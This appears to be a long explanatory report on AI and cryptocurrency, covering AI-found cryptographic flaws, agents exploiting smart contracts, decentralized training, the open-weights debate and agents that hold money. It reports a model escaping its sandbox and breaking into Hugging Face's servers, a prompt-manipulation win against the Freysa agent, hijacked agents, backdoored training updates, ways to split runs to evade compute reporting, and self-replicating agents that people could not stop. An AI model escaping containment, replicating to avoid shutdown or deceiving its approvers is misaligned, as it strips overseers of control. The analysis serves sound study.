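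But without names, outsiders can't tell which systems to fix first. People may spend heavily on replacing safe systems and delay replacing weak ones. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to interpret the warnings. The companies' reasoning also partly supports Buterin. They wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but outsiders can judge a system that way only if they learn how the attempts turned out. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy may not give defenders much extra time either.

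The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects to the NSA's role in these decisions. The agency protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it can gain when a weakness stays secret. He thinks the US government's process for weighing secrecy against public safety is biased. He wants NIST to speak for the government, and independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. Citing Reuters, he writes that the NSA has made the labs stop using AI for cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. He considers this unwise and doubts it can succeed.

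Private warnings also suit some systems much better than others. Officials could brief Cloudflare because it has a chief executive and engineers who can keep a secret while they prepare a fix. Bitcoin has no one who could receive such a briefing on behalf of its users. Anyone who wants to warn a cryptocurrency's owners has to warn everyone, including thieves. The Ethereum Foundation gave this kind of public warning when it named BN254 and told people to withdraw their money.

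Withholding the methods therefore seems right, at least for now. Withholding the names is harder to defend, especially after Prince publicly pointed to RSA and elliptic curves. Two AI companies and an intelligence agency say that bitcoin holders' savings are in no immediate danger. People who bought bitcoin to avoid relying on institutions have to trust all three on this or, in Szabo's preferred wording, are vulnerable to them.

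### How often AI agents break smart contracts

Smart contracts are unusually good targets for AI because their code is normally open to inspection and controls money directly, and no bank can cancel a theft. Researchers also use them to measure an agent's skill in dollars. They copy a blockchain onto their own computers, let the agent attack a contract there, and count how much money it would have taken.

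Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou's *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) reported that their system succeeded in 63% of the cases in one collection of past attacks. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a larger test in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 (51%) of 405 contracts that had been attacked between 2020 and 2025.

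Some of the models may have been trained on accounts of the older attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had hit after March 2025, when the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model, broke 17 of them, or half, for a simulated $4.5 million. The best model a year earlier had broken about 2%.

Those contracts all had a known flaw, which makes the test easier than a real search. The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. A thief would barely have covered that cost, but the price of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly.

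OpenAI and the venture firm Paradigm found similar progress in *EVMbench* (2026), which uses flaws that professional auditors had reported. GPT-5 succeeded in 31.9% of the attack tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later, succeeded in 72.2%. Models did less well at finding every flaw in a contract, or at fixing one without breaking something else. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so today's rates are probably higher.

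A developer can use the same models to check a contract before launch, but the rewards favour attackers. Gervais and Zhou estimated that if one contract in a thousand has a flaw, an attacker who scans them all breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000. An honest searcher needs a flaw worth $60,000 to break even, because the reward for reporting it is usually only a fraction of the money at risk. Many contracts also can't be changed after launch, so finding a flaw doesn't mean anyone can fix it.

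### Proving that code is correct

In September 2026 Buterin argued that AI now makes it possible to formally verify whole systems. Formal verification means writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its terms, so no attacker, however capable, can find a flaw that the proof has correctly ruled out.

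Trying to prove that code follows certain rules before launch could have prevented the attack on The DAO, for example. Its programmers could have required that the balances it recorded for members never add up to more than the ether it held. The attack broke this rule, so anyone trying to prove that the code followed it would have failed and found the mistake.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with a company called Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

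This is strong evidence that verification now takes less work, but the properties proved are narrow. For example, Claude proved that certain single-threaded test programs for a RISC-V library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it did not prove that the library does everything its users want. Smart contracts may be easier to verify fully, because most are short and their developers have a strong reason to get them right before launch.

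A proof also covers only the requirements that somebody thought to include. A lending contract may follow its rules and still lose all its funds because it relies on a market price that somebody can manipulate. As with FlashProve's Lean statements, users depend on whoever wrote or approved the list of requirements, though they can read it themselves. A proof about a program that uses cryptography also normally assumes that the cryptography is sound. Even if Tornado Cash's code had been proved correct, its users would still have needed to withdraw their money in December.

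## Spreading training and model weights beyond the large labs

Even if a company can prove which model produced each reply, it still decides who may use the model, what the model will refuse to do and how much to charge. If a few companies own all the strongest models, everyone else has to trust them with those decisions. Supporters of decentralized AI therefore want many people to help train models, share ownership of them and be able to download the weights.

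They have practical arguments too. Lui and colleagues point out that a single operator is a single point of failure, and that privacy rules keep it from accessing much useful data, such as medical records. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, take no side on whether decentralization is good overall, but they think it may have a real advantage in using private data, because people might let a model learn from their conversations or their car's sensors if the data never left their own machines.

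Publishing weights doesn't require decentralized training, which is much harder. A company can train a model in its own data centre and then let anyone download it, as the Chinese developers of Kimi and GLM have done.

### Training alone for H steps

The simplest way to split training across sites is for each site to hold a full copy of the model, train it on different text, and average its adjustments to the weights with those of the other sites after every step. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre, but sites connected over the internet would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's adjustments.

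In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, in which sites train separately and synchronize every *H* steps instead of after every step. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 at each of three sites and, after *H* steps, is 0.94, 0.97 and 0.88. The changes are −0.06, −0.03 and −0.12, which average −0.07, so in the simplest version all three sites start the next round from 0.93.

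Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives figures for training a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek's V3, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, one update is about 21 trillion bits. Sending it takes about four days, and receiving the combined update takes four more. Training a model like V3 takes about 235,000 steps. The table shows the effect of synchronizing every 500 steps, and then of also rounding each number to 4 bits.

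| When the sites synchronize | Bits per parameter | Synchronizations | Time spent moving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 32 | 235,000 | about 5,300 years |
| After every 500 steps | 32 | 470 | almost 11 years |
| After every 500 steps | 4 | 470 | about 16 months |

Sites can also leave most of the changes out of the updates they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model this way. Each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each number's rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank the update by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The site recorded what it left out and added 95% of it to its next update, so small changes that kept pointing in the same direction were eventually sent.

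With *H* set to 30, the sites trained for 20 minutes and then synchronized in 70 seconds, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. A single ordinary office connection would have been too slow for this. Lidin and colleagues say they limited each node's downloads to 500 megabits a second, but fetching 19 other sites' updates at that speed would take about ten minutes, so the limit presumably applied to each of a site's eight chips and not to the whole site.

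These savings reduce the model's quality somewhat, because its copies diverge while they train separately. According to Epoch AI, training across eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to train an equally good model.

Pluralis Research splits the model itself between machines, so a participant's chip doesn't need enough memory for all of it, and has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at problems, is easier to spread out because the machines making the attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to retrain an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

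### The largest runs

Brukhman, a cryptocurrency investor, argued in July that the usual account of an AI race between America and China leaves out a third competitor that is catching up (*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*). The published training runs support this claim only modestly. The computing figures in the table assume six operations per parameter per token, the usual rule of thumb. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

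| Model | Trained by | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect and approved partners, over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | Nous Research and approved partners, over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who met the requirements, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
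| Llama 2 70B | Meta, in data centres | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B was a technical achievement, the largest run of its kind when it appeared in March 2026. It performed about as well as a model Meta had released in 2023. But Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B.

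The group that trained it was also small. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but on average only about 17 took part in each round. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are data-centre equipment well beyond the means of hobbyists.

Decentralized training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the leading companies. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued, but it doubts this will happen this decade because someone would have to supply enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10^27, enough to train a leading model, but Bitcoin took well over a decade to attract that investment.

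The gap may be narrower than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B took. But those models also benefited from training methods that Anthropic keeps secret, which a network of strangers would have to discover independently.

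Some of the companies involved have become less decentralized. Prime Intellect used conventional centralized training for INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2. By October 2026 it was selling infrastructure for AI agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a swarm of more than 2,000 agents that rewrote one of the company's products using GLM-5.3, a model from a Chinese lab.

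Open projects can also get computing power without pooling it from strangers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a training run on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and 18 trillion training tokens, which requires about five times the computing used for Covenant-72B. Anyone can follow the training live. This gives outsiders much of the transparency that decentralized AI is meant to provide, although the project depends on one donor.

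### Paying strangers for useful work

Covenant-72B's contributors earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as translation, data storage or training. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. Miners receive 41% of the subnet's new tokens, validators receive 41%, and the subnet's creator receives 18% (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*).

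A validator could cheat by giving a friend a high score, so Bittensor caps scores at the median, weighted by stake. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.3, so the network cuts the third validator's score to 0.3. Validators also earn less when they stray from the consensus. This works as long as no group of colluding validators holds most of the stake. If the third validator held 51%, the median would be 0.9.

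Somebody still has to judge whether a training update is any good, and proving a training step cryptographically is far too slow. Covenant-72B used a faster test called Gauntlet. A validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying one contributor's update. An update that improves the predictions scores well. Each contributor is also assigned its own text. If an update helps more on random text than on the assigned text, the contributor probably copied somebody else's work, and its score turns negative.

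The validator tests only some of the contributors in each round and keeps a running ranking of them all. At most 20 updates go into the model per round. Before averaging, the system scales each update against the median size, so nobody can take over the model by submitting a very large one.

These checks are good at catching lazy or broken contributors. They are less likely to catch a saboteur whose update improves the model's predictions in general but also trains it to behave badly in response to a certain phrase. A small sample of ordinary text is unlikely to contain that phrase. Approved partners could do this too, but they would be easier to identify afterwards.

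The design also includes a trusted third party. Contributors exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, which was faster than connecting to each other directly and kept large files off the blockchain. Cloudflare could have stopped the run by closing the accounts, though it couldn't have altered the rules for rewards.

### Are the token networks decentralized?

In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) compared ten AI tokens to examine whether their decentralization was an illusion. For nearly all of them, the AI runs on ordinary servers, and the blockchain handles payments, access and votes. A customer can therefore check that a payment went through but usually can't check that the seller ran the promised model. Many projects copy the structure of a centralized AI service and add a token. Mafrur also found that the projects tend to be slower and harder to use than the services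 they are meant to replace, and that many of the models and datasets they offer closely resemble free ones available elsewhere.

His paper reviews how the projects work but doesn't measure how concentrated their control is. Lui and Sun measured this for Bittensor, using records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together command a majority.

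Lui and Sun, who produced these figures, work for FLock.io, which competes with Bittensor. They counted miners together with validators, although miners have less need for a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%, some of which may belong to other people who had delegated their tokens. The data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards between subnets. However, one person can own several wallets, so control may be more concentrated than it looks.

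Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards closely tracked their stake, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). For miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. The performance score itself depends on agreement among validators, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts and tying pay more closely to performance.

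Covenant AI, which developed Covenant-72B, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, about a month after publishing the model, and the price of Bittensor's token fell 15%. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, complained that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over the network. Dare accused Steeves of suspending the tokens due to Covenant's subnets, among other things. Steeves replied that he has no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. It is a bad sign that a leading developer on the network and its co-founder publicly disagree about who controls it, whichever of them is right.

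### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs on its own servers can fix the model or switch it off. It can also watch for misuse and close a customer's account. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to drop its safeguards, which takes far less computing than the original training. If the training was decentralized, there may be no single developer who could have decided against releasing the weights.

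Distributed training also weakens compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Large data centres are easy to find and belong to a few companies, but Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer could get round rules based on them. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations on one training run. A developer who needs 3 × 10^26 could rent from four companies, use 7.5 × 10^25 at each, and synchronize the parts occasionally over the internet, so that no single company would see a reportable run. If the companies shared information, they could look for regular bursts of data between the sites, but INTELLECT-1 synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

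A network with no coordinator at all would be even harder to regulate. If police seized some of the machines, the others could carry on and accept replacements, and no one would have the authority to stop the training run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had reached this stage, though some aimed to. Covenant-72B had not reached it either, because it relied on Cloudflare.

Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to lead, partly because they can adopt any method that decentralized projects invent. Some of these companies already train models across several data centres, but governments know who they are. Chip export controls also remain useful, since dispersed training doesn't reduce the number of chips a model needs. Epoch AI concludes only that rules enforced through large data centres can't be applied to models small enough to train without one.

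Whether monitoring works also depends on how small a dangerous model can be. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a leading model, inspectors would have to watch many more sites than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan wrote of "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more. Even so, the inspection threshold would have to fall as training methods improve, and a low threshold is particularly hard to enforce when training is dispersed.

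### The letter of July 2026

These objections became a public dispute in July, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Huang shared an open letter from 25 companies in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August, the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

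Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition. It argues that open weights let a business adapt a model to its needs, keep its data to itself and avoid dependence on one supplier. Its safety section concedes that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

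The signatories' last argument would be familiar to anyone in cryptocurrency, and Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz, Nous Research and Prime Intellect all signed. Buterin also sympathizes with labs that publish their weights. But most signatories have little interest in minimizing trust. Nvidia sells more chips if more organizations run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them on. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, joined a few days late. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only leading lab that declined.

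Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

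Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. A capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's claim is stronger for software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. Amodei's proposal has the advantage of not assuming an answer for every field. But a test before release can't show what a model will do after somebody retrains it, unless the testers try retraining it themselves. And Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would gain if strict tests kept free competitors off the market, though Amodei denies that this is his aim.

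### Coin Center's case for openness

Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, a newsletter by Peter Van Valkenburgh, makes the fullest case for open models from the cryptocurrency side. It responds to Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, who had suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism". Van Valkenburgh objected that nobody had called open-source software communist, and Ball answered that frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, requires enormous investment. Van Valkenburgh replied that the internet also needed vast investment, yet its core protocols stayed open and companies made their money from services built on top.

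On security, he compared restrictions on AI with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have kept a spare key to. Criminals and hostile states would never have used it, so it would have weakened only people who obeyed the rules. He thinks the safeguards on closed models do the same, citing a recent example. During a test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack's commands. It finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own computers without sending stolen passwords elsewhere.

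This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for giving everyone the same model, since a closed lab could also relax its safeguards for defenders it had vetted. Defenders would then need the lab's permission, which Van Valkenburgh wants to avoid. The Clipper comparison has a bigger flaw, because strong encryption mainly protects the person using it, whereas someone can use a model that is good at hacking to attack other people.

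Van Valkenburgh accepts that open technology will help criminals as well as dissidents. He considers concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates" and wants the law to punish what people do instead of controlling the tools they use. Most law on ordinary crime works this way. But punishment, like deposits, works badly when one act could kill a great many people and the culprit may not care about being caught.

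Van Valkenburgh also argues that accountability should follow power, so developers who can't seize users' money or stop their transactions shouldn't have to answer for them. This is reasonable for people who maintain a payment network, but the developer of an AI model has complete power over it until its release. Even on his principle, it seems fair to hold the developer responsible for the decision to release it.

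### Scott Alexander's questions

In his August essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says open weights could decide whether people enter an age of AI as free yeomen or as "corporate serfs". He also thinks open weights will probably prove unsustainable, because anyone can retrain an open model to hack all day. Although he is very worried about AI, he would rather wait for that to become clear than campaign for a ban, and he says most AI safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral too.

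His main argument about the danger of AI escaping human control concerns timing. The best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the leading companies learn to align their models, they will have about six months to prepare for unaligned open models. If they don't, open models aren't the main problem.

On misuse, he argues that governments hate paying to prevent disasters but react strongly after the first one. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Since most bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody, the first AI-assisted one will probably be small, and he expects a ban to follow at once. He admits that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no small attack before a large one. He thinks a wave of AI-assisted hacking would probably alarm governments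 first.

A ban after the first attack would also leave existing copies of the weights with the people who had them, although it could make further copies harder to find and stop companies from releasing stronger models. Alexander's plan is therefore safe only if the models released before the ban can do limited damage at most, even after years of retraining and with better software around them.

His calm also depends on training staying expensive. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with a leading algorithm could run their own frontier lab. He worries less now because people can use an open model but can't improve on it without enormous computing power. Decentralized training projects are trying to give them that power. Their largest runs are still hundreds of times smaller than the leading companies', so they haven't yet undermined his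 argument, but they would if they succeeded.

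## AI agents that hold their own money

Anyone who runs an AI model has to pay for the computers, whether the model's weights are open or secret, so people can stop most AI agents by no longer paying. Banks open accounts only for people and legal entities, so an agent spending ordinary money is spending somebody else's. A cryptocurrency account needs only a private key, which any program can generate and store. AI systems that hold assets and act through a blockchain are called on-chain agents.

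Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that blockchains suit software because nobody has to approve a new account. They can also handle very small payments. Card processors typically charge at least 30 cents per payment, which rules out buying a single answer from another model for a tenth of a cent. Two agents with no history together can put the money in a smart contract, which pays the seller once the seller proves it did the work. Xu thinks such contracts matter more for software than for people, because nobody can shame an agent or put it in prison. But they only help with work that a contract can check. A contract can verify that a certain model ran, for example, but not that its advice was good.

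An agent with an owner can often manage without a blockchain. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that several conventional payment companies already let agents buy things on a customer's behalf. Cheap small payments are useful to any agent, but opening an account without a legal identity matters mainly to an agent that has no owner or whose owner doesn't want to be found. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to try out financial dealings first in decentralized finance (trading and lending through smart contracts), because conventional finance would require identity checks. Gong adds that this doesn't make decentralized finance safer.

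### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on shipping costs, and the agent needs a price list that a website sells for 5 cents. The agent could pay with x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused. Payments are usually in USDC, a coin that the company Circle issues and keeps at one dollar.

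| Step | What happens | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model decides that it needs the list, and its software requests the page | The user can narrow the task or stop the agent |
| Offer | The website replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay | The user can look at the offer, if the agent is set to show it |
| Spending rules | The wallet compares the payment with its owner's limits | The owner can approve or reject anything above them |
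| Signature | The wallet signs an authorization to pay exactly 5 cents to that address | The owner can cancel the agent's key beforehand |
| Relay | A company called a facilitator sends the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee | The facilitator can decline to send it |
| Settlement | The USDC smart contract checks the signature and moves the money | Circle can freeze an account beforehand, but the owner can't reverse the payment afterwards |
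| Delivery | The website sends the list | The seller can choose to give a refund |

The spending rules are the best place to intervene because they apply before any money leaves the account. An ordinary Ethereum account has a single key that can spend everything in it. Xia and colleagues describe newer accounts that are smart contracts and can enforce rules. For example, an owner can give the agent a temporary key that expires at midnight and can spend no more than $20 a day. This works only if the agent can't get the owner's main key. The rules also cover only things like the amount and the recipient, so they can't detect that hidden instructions on a web page have tricked the agent into buying something.

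Buterin describes his own precautions in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). He thinks it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day unsupervised, with a person confirming anything above that. He calls this a new kind of two-factor confirmation, in which the factors are the human and the language model. People get distracted and models fall for attacks designed for them, so he hopes the two will rarely make the same mistake. This safeguard depends on the person reading the requests, and Marino and Juels warn that an agent might learn to get routine approval by deceiving people. Even with the limit, someone who hijacked the agent could take $3,000 in a month if the owner never checked the account.

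### What an x402 payment proves

A completed x402 payment proves that someone with the payer's key authorized it and that the money arrived, but not who controls the key, whether the buyer was an AI, or whether the seller delivered anything.

The facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, but it learns a lot about the purchase. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment request sends the seller and the facilitator a web address, a description and a reason, all in plain text. These may contain a name, an email address or a social security number. Control of the standard is now less concentrated, because the Linux Foundation (2026) launched an x402 Foundation with 40 members in July to look after it.

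Enthusiasts cite the hundreds of millions of x402 payments as proof that an economy of AI agents has arrived. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Coinbase's blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced the money to see whether it ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

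In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, such as those that the same account first funded. Some of these groups may be honest companies moving their customers' money around, so Ling and colleagues don't call these payments fake, but they also don't count them as evidence of independent demand. The remaining 15% may have gone to outsiders.

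The self-payments and loops made up 54% of the value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of real trade. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services in x402's main catalogue, so the true figure is somewhere between the two. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they belonged to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Facilitators pay the network fees, so anyone can inflate the payment figures cheaply. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would incur about $356,000 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Other estimates of x402's size therefore call for some caution. *Hardening x402* repeats an estimate of $600 million a year, but the payments that Ling and colleagues found on Base and a second blockchain, Solana, total about $69 million a year, including loops. The higher estimate may cover a busier period or more blockchains.

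### What ERC-8004 records

An agent also has to decide whom to pay. In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries to help it choose. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and the reputation registry collects scores from customers. These two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The third, the validation registry, is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, using the methods described earlier, such as cryptographic proofs, protected hardware, or repeating the work with a deposit at stake.

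*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for fake reviewers, meaning groups of wallets that appeared to be acting together.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service to offer | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who looked fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
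| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

The validation registry wasn't running on any of the three, so the strongest evidence the standard could provide was unavailable. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's proposers and suggested changes.

The reputation registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can easily do so from another wallet. More than 98% of reviews mention neither a payment nor a task. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a single perfect score can lift the typical rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trusting it. The paper proposes limiting how much money an agent can risk through each partner it knows. If agent A trusts agent B with $50 and B invents a thousand colleagues who all praise one another,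 A still can't lose more than $50 through them. This limits the damage without anyone having to spot the fakes, but honest newcomers will presumably find it hard to get work because nobody knows them yet.

Honest reviews can mislead customers too. An agent's registration is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can replace the model behind it at any time, so the reviews may describe a different system from the one a customer is about to hire.

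### From tools to self-sovereign agents

Most of these tools suit an agent that works for somebody. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that no longer need to. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a long-lived AI system that "can autonomously sustain its own operation" by obtaining and spending resources, without continuing human participation. Such an agent works without live supervision, pays its own costs, can move or copy itself between computers, and adapts when conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress toward this kind of agent.

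| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | End the program or cancel the accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start new copies faster than people remove them | Remove copies faster, or wait for conditions to change |
| 4 | Change its methods and code to keep going | No single company or government could easily do it |

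An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, including computing, outside services, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose developer says it can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. They also cite a blogging agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 posts, though the source is its builder's LinkedIn post. An agent with those costs and that income would have $32 a week left for everything else.

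At Level 3, copies have to appear faster than people remove them. If ten new copies start each day and people remove eight, the total grows by two a day. But this count leaves out that each copy has to pay for itself and may compete with the others for the same work. A platform that bans one copy may also learn to recognize the rest.

Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility" because wallets, rented computers and agents that write code already exist, and several companies accept cryptocurrency for computing or access to models. They accept that nobody has yet combined these into an agent that reliably supports itself. In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the AI system they cite completed only 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Small errors also build up over long tasks, and agents that modify themselves often break things that used to work.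 Much stronger models have appeared since then, so earning money is probably less of an obstacle now than the 2.5% suggests.

They also answer the objection that companies and governments will prevent such agents from appearing. In their view, central control affects how many there will be but can't rule them out, because an agent could spread across providers and countries. They think even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. This is reasonable, but keeping the number small would still greatly reduce the harm they could do.

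### What humans still did

Truth Terminal is the best-known early case. Andy Ayrey built it as a chatbot with its own account on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. A stranger then created a joke currency called GOAT, and the bot promoted it. According to Marino and Juels, the GOAT in its wallet rose in value to more than $1 million. The bot wrote the posts, but Ayrey chose which ones to publish and managed the money. The bot's wealth also depended on demand for a joke currency. Qu and colleagues say this is true of most such agents, so few of them could survive a change in fashion or in a platform's rules.

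Freysa, a game that began in November 2024, was closer to a real test of an agent's control over money. Its developers put a model in charge of a pot of ether and instructed it never to pay anyone. Players paid a fee for each message in which they tried to get the model to pay them, and most of the fees went into the pot. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd gave the model a false description of its payment function, and the player won about $47,000. People had designed the game, written the rule and supplied all the money. An instruction to a model is a much weaker safeguard than a spending limit in the wallet, which messages to the model could not have changed.

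Marino and Juels list two more expensive mistakes. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker got AIxbt, a popular agent with its own ether, to send $100,000. A daily spending limit would have prevented most of each loss.

On 17 February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, which he called the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* gives no figures for its earnings, but reports Buterin's observation that it ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, spreading copies across many computers would give little protection, because they would all depend on the same two suppliers. An agent built on an open-weight model could avoid this weakness if it could afford the computers.

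### The case for agents that nobody can tamper with

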